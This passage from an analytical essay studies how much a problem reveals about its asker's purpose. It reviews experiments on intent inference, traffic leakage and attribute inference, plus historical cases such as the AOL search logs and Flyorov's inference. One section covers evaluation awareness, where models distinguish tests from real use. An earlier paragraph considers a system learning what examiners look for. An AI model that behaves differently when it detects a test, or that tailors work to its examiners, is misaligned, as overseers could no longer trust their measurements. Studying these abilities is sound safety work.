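A problem reveals more about its purpose when the entries in its column of K differ more. When the system receives a problem, the odds of one purpose against another are multiplied by the ratio of their entries. A membrane problem triples the odds of a water plant against a power station, because their entries are 0.75 and 0.25. A heat problem leaves those odds unchanged, because both entries are 0.25, but it doubles the odds of an aircraft against either.

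A problem that every purpose produces equally often reveals nothing about the purpose behind it. Suppose all three kinds of asker spend half their requests on solving large sets of linear equations and the other half as before. For the equation requests, the system can do no better than its prior guess, so its overall chance of guessing correctly falls from 0.6875 to about 0.594. A problem that only one purpose produces reveals that purpose with certainty, even if it is too rare to affect the average leak much.

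This supports Hubinger's emphasis on abstract problems, but removing the name of the application does not make a problem general. A request might ask about air flowing over a curved surface at about 80% of the speed of sound, at −56 °C and a little over a fifth of sea-level pressure. It does not mention aircraft, but these conditions are typical for an airliner at cruising height, and a power station builder would seldom need them. The three broad problems in the example therefore leave out much of what a real solver would see. With temperatures, pressures and materials included, X has many more possible values, and the entries in a column can differ far more.

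Some details reveal little about a problem's purpose, such as a temperature that many industries use or a standard component that several unrelated projects may need. A problem's length or technical difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how much it leaks. A short question about an unusual material may leak more than a long calculation, because the question may serve only one purpose and the calculation hundreds.

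### How far the leak weakens the proposal

One defence of domain-restricted AI is that a purpose is a very limited kind of human model. Knowing that someone is building a water plant does not reveal what would flatter or deceive that person. Kumar and Garrabrant's warnings about manipulation concern good psychological models. They also treat information about people as a matter of degree, and prefer a system whose knowledge has little mutual information with human preferences. In the invented example, the mutual information between purpose and problem is about 0.48 bits, out of the 1.5 bits needed to identify the purpose. A leak of this size would not enable the system to trick its users.

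Purposes may still matter to the argument about checking an AI's work, because a purpose is a clue to who will judge the answer. If the membrane is for drinking water, a health regulator will probably examine the design, and an engineering system might reasonably study the regulator's published standards, since they are technical documents. The system could then begin to learn what examiners look for without training on a description of human behaviour. This requires several steps beyond the leak itself, and the theory doesn't show that a system would take them.

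The leak does little damage to the claim that domain restriction reduces risk. Kumar and Garrabrant made that claim while acknowledging that tasks carry information about their origins. The leak is a more serious problem for a design that is safe only if the system never considers the people behind its problems. Hubinger's version relies on inspection to enforce this boundary, but if a system connects a membrane with a water plant, inspectors would struggle to tell whether it is inferring the asker's purpose or working out which salts the membrane has to remove.

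## Experiments on inferring what a request leaves unsaid

A careful reader can find a request's purpose if the request restates it in other words. Otherwise, the reader has to know which purposes usually lead to such requests, as recorded in the correlation matrix K. Researchers have tested both kinds of inference, often in the same experiment, and success rates range from 3% to over 90%. To interpret a rate, we need to know what the observer saw, how strictly the researchers marked the answers, and how often the observer would have been right without seeing anything.

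### Reconstructing a request from tool calls

Many AI assistants pass part of a task to outside software, such as a map service or a medical database. The Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic, specifies how they do this. The company that runs a tool has its own description of the tool, the parameters the assistant sends and the result the tool returns, but it does not receive the user's message.

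In *IntentMiner*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a company could work out what the user had asked for. They used ToolACE, a machine-written collection of 11,300 dialogues, of which 1,043 call at least one tool. For each call, a language model guessed the user's aim from the tool's name and description, then revised the guess using the parameters, and again using the result. A last step merged the guesses into one statement. Three other language models compared this statement with the user's real message and marked it correct or incorrect. The table gives the percentage of statements each of these models marked correct.

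| Model that inferred the request | Judge: GPT-5 | Judge: Claude 4 | Judge: DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.1 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 84.0 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3 | 74.8 | 71.0 | 73.8 | 73.2 |

The judges differ by less than four points in every row, so they were about equally strict. This does not show that they accepted the same answers, or that a person would have agreed with them. The judges also had lenient instructions, which required them to ignore differences in wording and accept an aim similar to the real one. In one case, the user asked for a list of upcoming events about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, starting with the first page of results. The model inferred that the user wanted a list of future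 Azure operational events.

A more serious weakness is that the parameters often repeat the request. One user asked for heart-healthy food, mentioning high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes. The assistant called a tool named "Heart_Healthy_Food_Recommender" and passed it all three conditions as parameters. The model inferred that the user wanted to manage all three through diet. The company running the tool does learn something sensitive, but that information was already explicit in the parameters it received.

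Another example in *IntentMiner* comes closer to inferring an unstated purpose. A user who was thinking of investing in a bank asked for its quarterly report, two financial ratios and a credit risk assessment. The calls contained the bank's identifier and figures, but not the word "invest". The model suggested "potential investment or lending decisions", drawing on knowledge of why people examine a bank's accounts to narrow the purpose to two possibilities, one of them right. The overall scores do not separate cases like this from cases like the heart diet.

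With the same language models, Yao and colleagues' step-by-step method did 16.73% better on average than simpler instructions. Both versions received the same information, so the comparison measures the method and not the leak. They came closer to measuring the leak when they withheld one kind of information at a time. Withholding any one kind lowered the agreement score by 14% to 22%. Without the parameters, for example, the model could tell that a user wanted to know a country's languages, but it did not name Brazil.

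### Naming the goals behind a plan

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave language models a task whose input left out part of what the person wanted. In their motivating example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, assuming that it will use a credit card at the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees. The instruction was correct but left out two of the customer's goals.

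The large-scale test used five standard problem sets from automated planning research, with 100 problems generated for each. In Blocksworld, a robot arm stacks blocks. The other four involve making sandwiches for children, scheduling delivery drivers, directing planetary rovers and pointing satellites. The person had two to six true goals, each an exact fact such as "block 5 is on block 1", and the robot received only some of them. The person also held two to four false beliefs about the starting situation.

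The language model was given the robot's incomplete goals, the real and the imagined starting situations, the rules for every action and the plan that the person expected the robot to follow. It had to name all the person's goals. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every goal and nothing else. The table shows the results for the two models that completed most of the problems, using the wording that worked better overall.

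| Problem set | Gemma-4-26B: hidden goals found | Gemma-4-26B: whole answer correct | Qwen3.5-27B: hidden goals found | Qwen3.5-27B: whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 33% | 13% | 44% | 19% |
| Childsnack | 49% | 20% | 52% | 24% |
| Driverlog | 37% | 31% | 66% | 39% |
| Rovers | 48% | 22% | 75% | 52% |
| Satellite | 30% | 4% | 55% | 12% |

A third model, Mistral-Small-24B, got 3% of the Blocksworld answers entirely right. None of the models asked the person a question unless told to.

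The text doesn't state the hidden goals, but the plan is evidence of them. If the robot was told only to put block 5 on block 1, and the plan also puts block 3 on block 4, the person probably wanted that too. But a plan also has by-products. Suppose block 2 starts on top of block 1. The robot must move block 2 before it can put block 5 there, and the plan puts block 2 on the table. The person may have wanted it there, or it may just have been in the way. The plan would be the same either way, so even a perfect observer would sometimes guess wrong. Sikes and Sreedharan give no figure for how well a perfect observer would do, and without one we cannot tell how much of the failure is due to the models.

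In another experiment, the models wrote questions about the person's goals, and a separate language model that knew the true goals answered them. With these answers, Gemma's Blocksworld score rose from 13% to 42%, which is still low given that the answers often listed the goals outright. Qwen's score on the rover problems fell from 52% to 37%, probably in part because it added goals the person did not have to 36% of its answers, up from 11%. The answering model also made mistakes, such as claiming that the robot's list of goals was complete.

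### Why one test looks easy and the other hard

Much of the gap between Gemini's 85.5% and Qwen's 12% on the satellite problems comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as right only if the model finds every hidden goal. In four of the five planning sets, the person had about two hidden goals on average. A model that finds each goal independently 75% of the time finds both about 56% of the time. Qwen found 75% of the hidden goals in the rover problems and got 52% of the answers entirely right. The satellite problems averaged about three hidden goals, and Qwen found 55% of them. Under the same assumption, it would find all three about 17% of the time, and it scored 12%. This rough calculation uses rounded averages, but it also fits Qwen's other three results.

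The judges in *IntentMiner*, by contrast, accepted one general statement of the user's aim, so a statement that captured most of the request would pass there but fail the planning test. If the judges had required every detail, they would have rejected the Azure answer because it left out the first page of results.

The information differed too. A tool call contains the details the tool needs, many of which the assistant copies from the user's message. Yao and colleagues found that between 75% and 84% of the names in the original messages reappeared in the inferred requests. The nearest equivalent in the planning test is the share of hidden goals found, which was between 30% and 75% for Gemma and Qwen. This gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures, and is about what we would expect when an observer has to deduce details instead of copying them.

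The models also differed. Sikes and Sreedharan tested medium-sized models that anyone can download and left paid models to future work. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what the strongest systems of 2026 could infer from the same plans.

### What an agent's traffic reveals

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web many times. An outsider who sees only the searches falls between the tool company and the observer of the plan, because the searches reveal only some of the user's words.

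In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 tasks in which an agent uses a company's private documents and, in most cases, public web pages. A language model acting as an observer sees the agent's web searches in order, but not the documents or the answer. In one example, an agent searches twice for the growth in a grocer's online traffic in 2020, then for the year in which Instagram's share of some content was 15%. No single search connects the grocer with the number, but the observer can infer that the agent found the growth figure, 15%, in a private file and used it in the next search.

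The researchers measured whether the observer could predict the question under research, answer a set question about the private documents, or state a private fact without any prompting. With an agent built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the observer recovered a private answer or fact at least partly in 34.0% of tasks. Training the agent only to answer better increased the leakage, while training it on privacy as well cut the rate to 6.5%. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke leaks, so 34.0% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The question under research is the closest thing here to a purpose, but the searches partly restate it.

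Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, gave the observer much less information. An internet provider cannot read an encrypted page, but it can usually see which site a customer visits. An agent's visits reveal more than ordinary browsing because the agent goes to between 70 and 140 sites in a short time to answer one question. Jeong and colleagues ran agents on questions from public search-engine competitions and asked a language model to reconstruct each question from the list of sites visited. In the main test, they first showed the model five example lists, each with the question that produced it.

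They scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1 in several ways. One score measures whether the reconstructed question has the same goal as the original, and another is a language model's overall rating of how similar the two are. The table gives both scores for one set of 20 test questions.

| What the observer saw | Same goal | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Full page addresses | 0.81 | 0.60 |
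| All site names | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| All site names, but no worked examples | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 10% of site names | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 2% of site names | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The paper's summary describes the result as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in the prompts. The last row suggests that this is overstated. The agent visited about 70 sites per question in this set, so an observer who sees 2% of them sees only one or two names, yet the goal score is still 0.35. Many questions share a broad goal, such as learning about a topic or comparing options, and the scoring model was instructed to be generous with partial matches, so a vague reconstruction can get a moderate score. The overall similarity score is stricter, and it rises from 0.10 to 0.42 as the observer sees more sites, so the names do carry information.

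The worked examples give the observer a small sample of K by showing how questions and sites go together. Adding them raised the goal score from 0.67 to 0.77. Most of what the observer needed was therefore already in the language model, which had learned in training what people look for on particular kinds of site.

The site names often reveal the subject of the question, though they do not contain the question itself. If a user asked how to recognise depression and find help for a friend, the agent would visit mental health sites. An observer could reconstruct most of that question without discovering that it concerned a friend, and the omission would barely affect the scores.

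Jeong and colleagues then tried to infer facts about the user. They took 50 invented people, each described by 32 traits, and had a language model write a week of questions for each person. The model worked five of the traits into the questions, openly or by implication. The observer's answers for these five typically scored above 0.7 out of 1. Answers for the other 27 traits usually scored lower but often above 0.5, which suggests that questions reveal more than their writer intended.

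We can call these scores a leak only if they beat what an observer could guess without seeing any traffic. Health insurance had the highest score, 0.98, followed by military veteran status at 0.90. If the invented people resemble the American population, most have insurance and few are veterans, so an observer could score nearly as well by always giving the common answer. The improvement with more data is better evidence of a leak. From three to seven sessions, the average score rose from 0.48 to 0.56 for traits of opinion and personality, and from 0.39 to 0.45 for demographic traits.

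### When only the size and timing of messages are visible

An eavesdropper can learn something about a request even without seeing site names. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) argued that encrypted traffic from an ordinary chatbot reveals little beyond how long and how often people talk to it, while agents that use several tools leave recognisable patterns. A later benchmark found that chatbot traffic reveals more than that.

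Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to ten language models, 100 times each, and recorded only the size, direction and timing of the data packets. The prompts fell equally into six categories: summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. A classifier trained on labelled recordings identified the category correctly 76.7% of the time on average. Random guessing would be right one time in six, so the leakage factor is about 4.6, or 2.2 bits out of a possible 2.6. This is one of the few experiments here with a clear prior, so its result is easy to compare with the theory.

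The category leaks because it affects the answer. Requests for code, for example, tend to produce output with a different length and rhythm from requests for summaries. With only ten prompts in each category, however, part of the success may come from features of those particular prompts.

In the same benchmark, teams of AI agents worked on ten kinds of task, including fixing software faults, analysing contracts and reasoning about medical cases. A classifier identified the kind of task from the traffic up to 90.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The traffic contains no words, so nothing in it restates the request. But the classifier identifies only the kind of work, which is much broader than its purpose, so an eavesdropper could learn that someone is asking for code without learning what the code is for.

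### Personal facts in ordinary text

Researchers have been trying to infer who wrote a text for longer than they have been trying to infer why. Early programs guessed an author's age and gender. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues used general-purpose language models to try to infer eight personal attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles. According to *SPARC* (2026), which extends this work to transcribed speech, they found that the models could infer such facts without having memorised the text in training.

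*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces instructions adapted from theirs. The model plays an expert investigator in a guessing game. It reads one author's public comments, reasons step by step about their content and language, and gives its three best guesses for an attribute. Measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers count those guesses. If an attribute has only three possible values, a model that gets credit when any of its three guesses is right cannot fail.

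Staab and colleagues did not publish their profiles, because real people had written them. Later researchers built a substitute called SynthPAI, for which language models with invented identities wrote over 7,800 Reddit-style comments. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) inferred SynthPAI's eight attributes with a success rate of 86.7%, and reached 84.6% on another collection, PANDORA. Their program could cite supporting posts for over 98% of its predictions. Simpler methods that read the text directly came within two percentage points of its success rate on SynthPAI.

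Khan and colleagues describe the clues to personal facts as indirect and scattered over many ordinary posts. An author might mention a commute in one post and a night shift in another, and a reader who puts them together can guess the author's occupation. The reader infers the fact through a correlation, although some real posts will also state such facts plainly. Another research group built a dataset of more than 300,000 Reddit users by searching for sentences in which people disclose such facts themselves.

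These experiments do not apply directly to the purpose of a single question. A person's age or occupation affects everything they write, so each post adds evidence about the same secret, but a purpose may lie behind only one question. The experiments also used social posts, which people fill with details of their lives, rather than technical problems, where an engineer would normally omit such details.

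### Recognising a test

Tests of AI systems more directly measure the ability to infer an unstated purpose. A developer may send a model much the same request as an ordinary user, but to see how it responds rather than to get something done. The model has to work out which of the two sent the request, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

They usually score it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Suppose we draw one transcript of a test and one of ordinary use, and a model rates how much each looks like a test. AUROC is the chance that the test gets the higher rating, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. An observer who guesses without seeing the transcripts is right half the time, so an AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to a leakage factor of 0.83/0.5 = 1.66.

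Joe Needham and colleagues carried out the first systematic measurement in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team assembled 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and tested nine leading models. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which the model carries out a task in several steps.

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After reading a transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the likely motivation was to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. Its rating was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions for each model separately, using a fifth of the transcripts, because a question that works well with one model can fail with another.

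All 12 models did better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. OpenAI's models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 in order of release.

Some of this success comes from clues other than the request's purpose:

- **Format.** Of the test transcripts, 76% were chats, against 56% of the real ones. A model that called every chat a test and every longer task real would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.60 without reading a word.
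- **Writing style.** The transcripts include the replies as well as the requests. Every model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less like a test than those with other systems. Li and colleagues attribute 11.25% of the variation in ratings for real transcripts to which system had written the replies, and trace this mainly to style.
- **Open signs of testing.** Some transcripts contain explicit signs of an evaluation, so in those cases the purpose was at least partly in the input.

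Asking about tests also gives the model the list of possible purposes, and may make it too ready to identify transcripts as tests. If this raises every rating equally, AUROC stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be stronger for ambiguous transcripts. They treat their scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked.

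Other researchers avoid the question by examining a model's internal activity while it reads. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for six models, a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the separation improves steadily with model size. Both results show that the distinction is present inside the models, but not that the models use it.

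All these measurements involve only two possible purposes, but there is some evidence of finer inference. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 read transcripts of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and often identified the precise purpose of the test. Designers build each of these tests around a particular behaviour, so the purpose shapes the whole scenario, whereas few engineering questions would be so closely tied to one use.

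### How close the tests come to technical problems

None of these experiments tested whether an observer could infer from purely technical problems what people would use the solutions for. The planning problems are technical in form and contain no personal details, but their hidden goals are the same kind of goal as the stated ones. Inferring that a person also wanted block 3 on block 4 does not explain why they wanted the blocks stacked.

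The software tasks in *EvalDetectBench* come nearest to testing whether a model can infer the unstated purpose of a request. They include problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real faults in published programs. GPT-5.4 gave almost opposite answers about these transcripts depending on the question. When Li and colleagues asked where an interaction came from, its answers pointed to a test, with a score above 0.89. When they asked about the motivation, the score was between 0.00 and 0.05, because GPT-5.4 took the aim to be a practical repair. Both answers are reasonable, since a programmer once needed the fault fixed and a tester later reused it. Li and colleagues did not ask what the program was for, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-5.4 could have told a repair for a bank from one for a hospital.

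## Records of purposes inferred from real questions

In an experiment, the researchers know the hidden purpose of a request because they chose it. With real questions, someone has to find out afterwards what the asker wanted, and often nobody can. In an early case, a check confirmed one inference and undermined another.

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that more than 650,000 people had made over three months, with their names replaced by numbers. AOL withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied it. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, reported on a user who had searched for "numb fingers" and "60 single men". Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, quotes the part of their article that explains how they found her. She had also searched for landscapers in Lilburn,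 Georgia, homes sold in one housing development, and several people with the surname Arnold. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers.

This identified who had made the searches, but not why. Arnold often looked up her friends' ailments, so anyone who assumed her medical searches were about her own symptoms would have been wrong about her health.

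### Symptoms searched before a diagnosis

Ten years later, Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016), in *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs*, searched logs from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, for signs of pancreatic cancer in people who might not yet know they had it. Doctors often find this cancer too late to treat it, partly because early symptoms such as back pain and indigestion usually have other causes.

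The researchers found 3,203 people who had typed something like "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". Of these, 1,072 had earlier searched for at least one of 20 symptoms. For comparison, the researchers took about 3.03 million people who had searched for the symptoms but never for pancreatic cancer. They excluded anyone who made more than a fifth of their searches about health, because many such people were probably health professionals. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, using only searches made at least a week before the one that reported a diagnosis.

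The classifier's AUROC was 0.90, but a warning of possible cancer must rarely be wrong. When Paparrizos and colleagues allowed between one and ten false alarms per 100,000 healthy searchers, the classifier detected between 5% and 15% of the cases. At the strictest setting, it flagged 52 people correctly and 30 wrongly. At the loosest, it would produce about 300 false alarms and at most about 160 correct ones.

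In this sample, about one person in 2,800 later reported a diagnosis. Among the 82 people flagged at the strictest setting, nearly two in three did. Yet the chance of guessing correctly about a randomly chosen searcher rises only from 99.9646% to 99.9653%, because "no" is still the best guess for everyone else. The one-try leakage is therefore almost zero, even though a few people's searches reveal a great deal.

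Most individual searches revealed little. A search for back pain counted slightly against cancer, presumably because so many healthy people have it. A search for back pain followed by one for yellowing skin or eyes counted towards cancer. The strongest sign was the number of different symptoms a person had looked up. Estimates of age and sex, together with location, gave an AUROC of only 0.66 by themselves, so the searches added a lot.

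The signs also appeared early. Among 337 people with long enough records, the classifier at its strictest setting found 24 cases one week before the reported diagnosis and 22 cases 21 weeks before.

Paparrizos and colleagues had no medical records to confirm that anyone had cancer, so they looked at what people searched for in the following weeks. More than 40% of those who reported a diagnosis looked up treatments, often by technical names such as the Whipple procedure, an operation on the pancreas. More than 20% looked up relevant drugs. In the comparison group, only 0.5% ever searched for treatments and 0.02% for the drugs.

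This is reasonable evidence that the reported diagnoses were real, but the comparison makes it look stronger than it is. People in the comparison group had never searched for pancreatic cancer, so we would expect few of them to look up its treatments. A patient's husband might also search for the Whipple procedure, and the logs would treat the couple as one person if they shared a computer. On the other hand, some of the 30 people counted as false alarms may have had the disease without ever searching for it by name.

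The main analysis also left out most of the roughly 480,000 people who had searched for pancreatic cancer, because they never reported a diagnosis and the researchers could not tell which were patients. Results were similar when the researchers added such people to a separate test set. White and Horvitz (2016), in *Evaluation of the Feasibility of Screening Patients for Early Signs*, applied the method to lung cancer, again inferring diagnoses from searches instead of using medical records.

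### How AI companies classify conversations

AI companies now classify millions of conversations by purpose, though into much broader categories. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. The researchers had a language model read each message, along with up to ten earlier ones, and read none themselves. The model decided whether the message was for work and whether the user was asking for information, wanted something done or was merely expressing a feeling. It also assigned the message to one of 24 kinds of request, which the researchers grouped into seven topics.

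Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never observe the correct answer for many of these categories, because the categories describe a user's intention. So they compared the model with human raters on messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

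| What the raters judged | Between two people | Between the model and the most common human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the message was for work | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Whether the user was satisfied | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The model's higher figures do not show that it judged better than a person. The most common of three answers is easier to agree with than another single rater's answer, because it removes many individual mistakes. The people also read a language model's one-sentence summary of what the user was trying to do, which may have drawn their answers towards the model's.

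Agreement among raters is also weak evidence that they are right when they all make the same assumption. The instructions give "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message that is probably not for work. Most raters would agree, but a beautician might ask it for a client.

Of these judgements, the researchers could compare only those about satisfaction with users' own reports; they had no such reports about purposes. They collected about 60,000 replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model was 9.5 times as likely to classify the user's next message as satisfied after a thumbs-up as after a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, it was about equally likely to classify the user as satisfied or dissatisfied.

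For technical requests, the categories record the kind of help but not what it was for. "Technical help" covers programming, calculations and data analysis, and its share of messages fell from 12% in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to tools outside ChatGPT. Their model also assigned messages to this category less often than people did. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the figures to September 2026 but still excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably underrepresents technical use.

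A separate classification matches messages to 332 work activities, such as buying goods or investigating legal matters. Two people who classified 100 messages this way agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.37 in the results table and 0.27 in the text. One example in the model's instructions is a database error caused by a duplicate email address, with the suggested explanation that the user wants to fix a bug. A programmer could also infer from the error that the software probably has user accounts, but the classification has no way to record that. In another example, the explanation mentions an acquisition, which the user had already stated by asking to value "this company we're looking to acquire". Requests in *IntentMiner* often stated their purpose too.

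Anthropic uses similar methods. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced a measure that divides conversations into work, education and personal use, which it obtains by asking its model, Claude, about anonymised transcripts. In June, Anthropic (2026) combined this measure with a classification of Claude's output, such as an essay or code.

| What Claude produced | For work | For personal use |
|---|---|---|
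| Database queries | 82% | not given |
| Marketing content | 80% | not given |
| Plans or strategies | 44% | 49% |
| Translations | 42% | 44% |
| Creative writing | 13% | over 80% |

If the labels are right, these percentages are posteriors. Someone who knows only that a user wanted a database query can guess "work" and be right 82% of the time, while the best guess for a translation is right only 44%. But Claude assigns both labels from the same transcript. If it assumes that people write database queries at work, the table will reflect that assumption whether or not it is true. The table may therefore be better evidence of the correlation matrix K that Claude has learned than of the one that describes its users.

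We can partly check the labels against events outside the conversations. The personal share of chats rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, as expected. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. In an earlier report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations between November and February, partly because some students were on holiday. These patterns suggest that the labels are roughly right on average, though they cannot confirm the label on any one conversation. They also show that the date of a request can help someone infer its purpose.

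A survey of about 9,700 Claude users provides a more direct check on a related inference, guessing people's jobs from what they ask. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for other things. An observer who guessed people's jobs from their requests would therefore miss many managers. The same guess might work better for programmers, since computing and mathematical jobs accounted for roughly 30% of both respondents and usage. The comparison uses only totals, and the respondents were not a representative sample.

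### Papers that stopped appearing

The absence of questions can also reveal a purpose. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a popular account, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build a bomb too. A review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* also attributes his conclusion to the sudden disappearance of nuclear articles from American publications.

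Flyorov knew what should have been there. Only two years earlier, according to the Nuclear Museum, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being struck. Someone outside the field might have missed the gap or taken it for a loss of interest.

Flyorov was right, but the Soviet government had already learned of the Western work from spies. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had discovered the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. This intelligence is independent evidence for his inference. It also means that his letter was not the government's first news of a Western bomb, although popular versions of the story can suggest it was.

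An invented calculation shows what his reasoning depended on. Suppose Flyorov gave a 20% chance to a secret bomb programme, and thought that such a programme would silence the journals with probability 0.9. If they would otherwise fall silent with probability 0.05, the silence raises the chance of a programme to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82.

But war also takes physicists away from their usual research. If there was an even chance that the journals would fall silent for a reason like this, the probability of a programme is only 0.31, and "no programme" is still the better guess.

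Soviet physics provides an example of this innocent explanation. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Holloway describes a paper in which Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kg of material. They never published it, because Germany invaded. An American who noticed that Soviet papers on chain reactions had stopped could have reasoned as Flyorov did and inferred a Soviet bomb programme before there was one.

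In the theory, silence is another possible output of the channel, so it needs its own column in the table. A company that asks a solver about membranes every week and then stops may have finished the job, run out of money or begun something it wants to hide. The solver can learn from the silence only if it has kept earlier questions and knows how often the company usually asks.

### Comparing the records with the experiments

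Flyorov's inference is famous because it was correct. Nobody has collected the letters of scientists who noticed a similar gap and drew the wrong conclusion, so his case shows that such an inference can succeed but not how often it does. The same is true of Thelma Arnold's case, since a newspaper has little reason to write about users its reporters could not trace. The cancer study avoids this problem because it includes its failures. The AI companies also count every conversation in their samples, but they do not know the true purposes, so they cannot say how many labels are wrong.

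The records match the experiments in two ways. Several questions from one person reveal more than a single question does, as both the cancer study and the tests of attribute inference found. Broad purposes are also easier to identify than specific ones. In Chatterji and colleagues' study, human raters agreed more about whether a message was for work than about its topic, and models in the experiments described a request's general aim more reliably than they listed every hidden goal. The second similarity is only suggestive, because raters can agree and still be wrong.

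The settings differ most in how common the secret is. Tests of whether models recognise an evaluation use similar numbers of tests and real conversations, while a real observer may be looking for something rare. In the group of 337 cases with long records, the cancer classifier could find about 72% of cases a week ahead while flagging 10% of the comparison group. If the two groups were the same size, about 88% of its alarms would be correct. But the comparison group had more than 945,000 people, so only about one alarm in 390 would be correct. An observer looking for one unusual purpose among millions of technical requests would face the same difficulty, even with a model that does well in a balanced test.

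None of these records pairs technical requests with the askers' own explanations of what the answers were for. AI companies could collect this information. Anthropic already links survey answers to people's sessions, so it could ask users what a particular request was for and compare their answers with Claude's guess.

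## Ways to pose a problem that reveal less

An asker can make a problem's purpose harder to infer by showing the solver less, by adding problems that serve no purpose, or by disguising the problem in a way that only the asker can undo. Each method requires extra work, makes the answer less useful, or does both.

### Merging problem types

In the three-purpose example, the asker is building an aircraft, a power station or a water plant and poses an airflow, heat or membrane problem. Seeing the problem raises the solver's chance of guessing the purpose from 0.5 to 0.6875, a factor of 1.375. The asker can hide the difference between two of the problems by requesting both answers whenever they need either one and ignoring the other. The solver then receives only two kinds of request, the pair or the remaining problem.

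| Problems the solver cannot tell apart | Chance of guessing the purpose | Leakage factor | Largest factor for any prior on purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6875 | 1.375 | 1.75 |
| airflow and heat | 0.6875 | 1.375 | 1.75 |
| heat and membrane | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| airflow and membrane | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

Merging the airflow and heat problems does not reduce the one-try leak, because the solver can still see the membrane problem, the only one that changes the solver's guess. Merging the heat and membrane problems removes the one-try leak entirely. After the merged request, an aircraft and a water plant each have a probability of 2/5, so the solver gains nothing by changing the guess from "aircraft".

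Merging heat with membrane still leaves some information. An airflow problem rules out a water plant, and the merged request raises the probability of one from 1/4 to 2/5, which would help someone looking specifically for water plants. Merging airflow with membrane leaves less information. The mutual information between purpose and request falls to about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.20 for heat and membrane and 0.48 with no merging.

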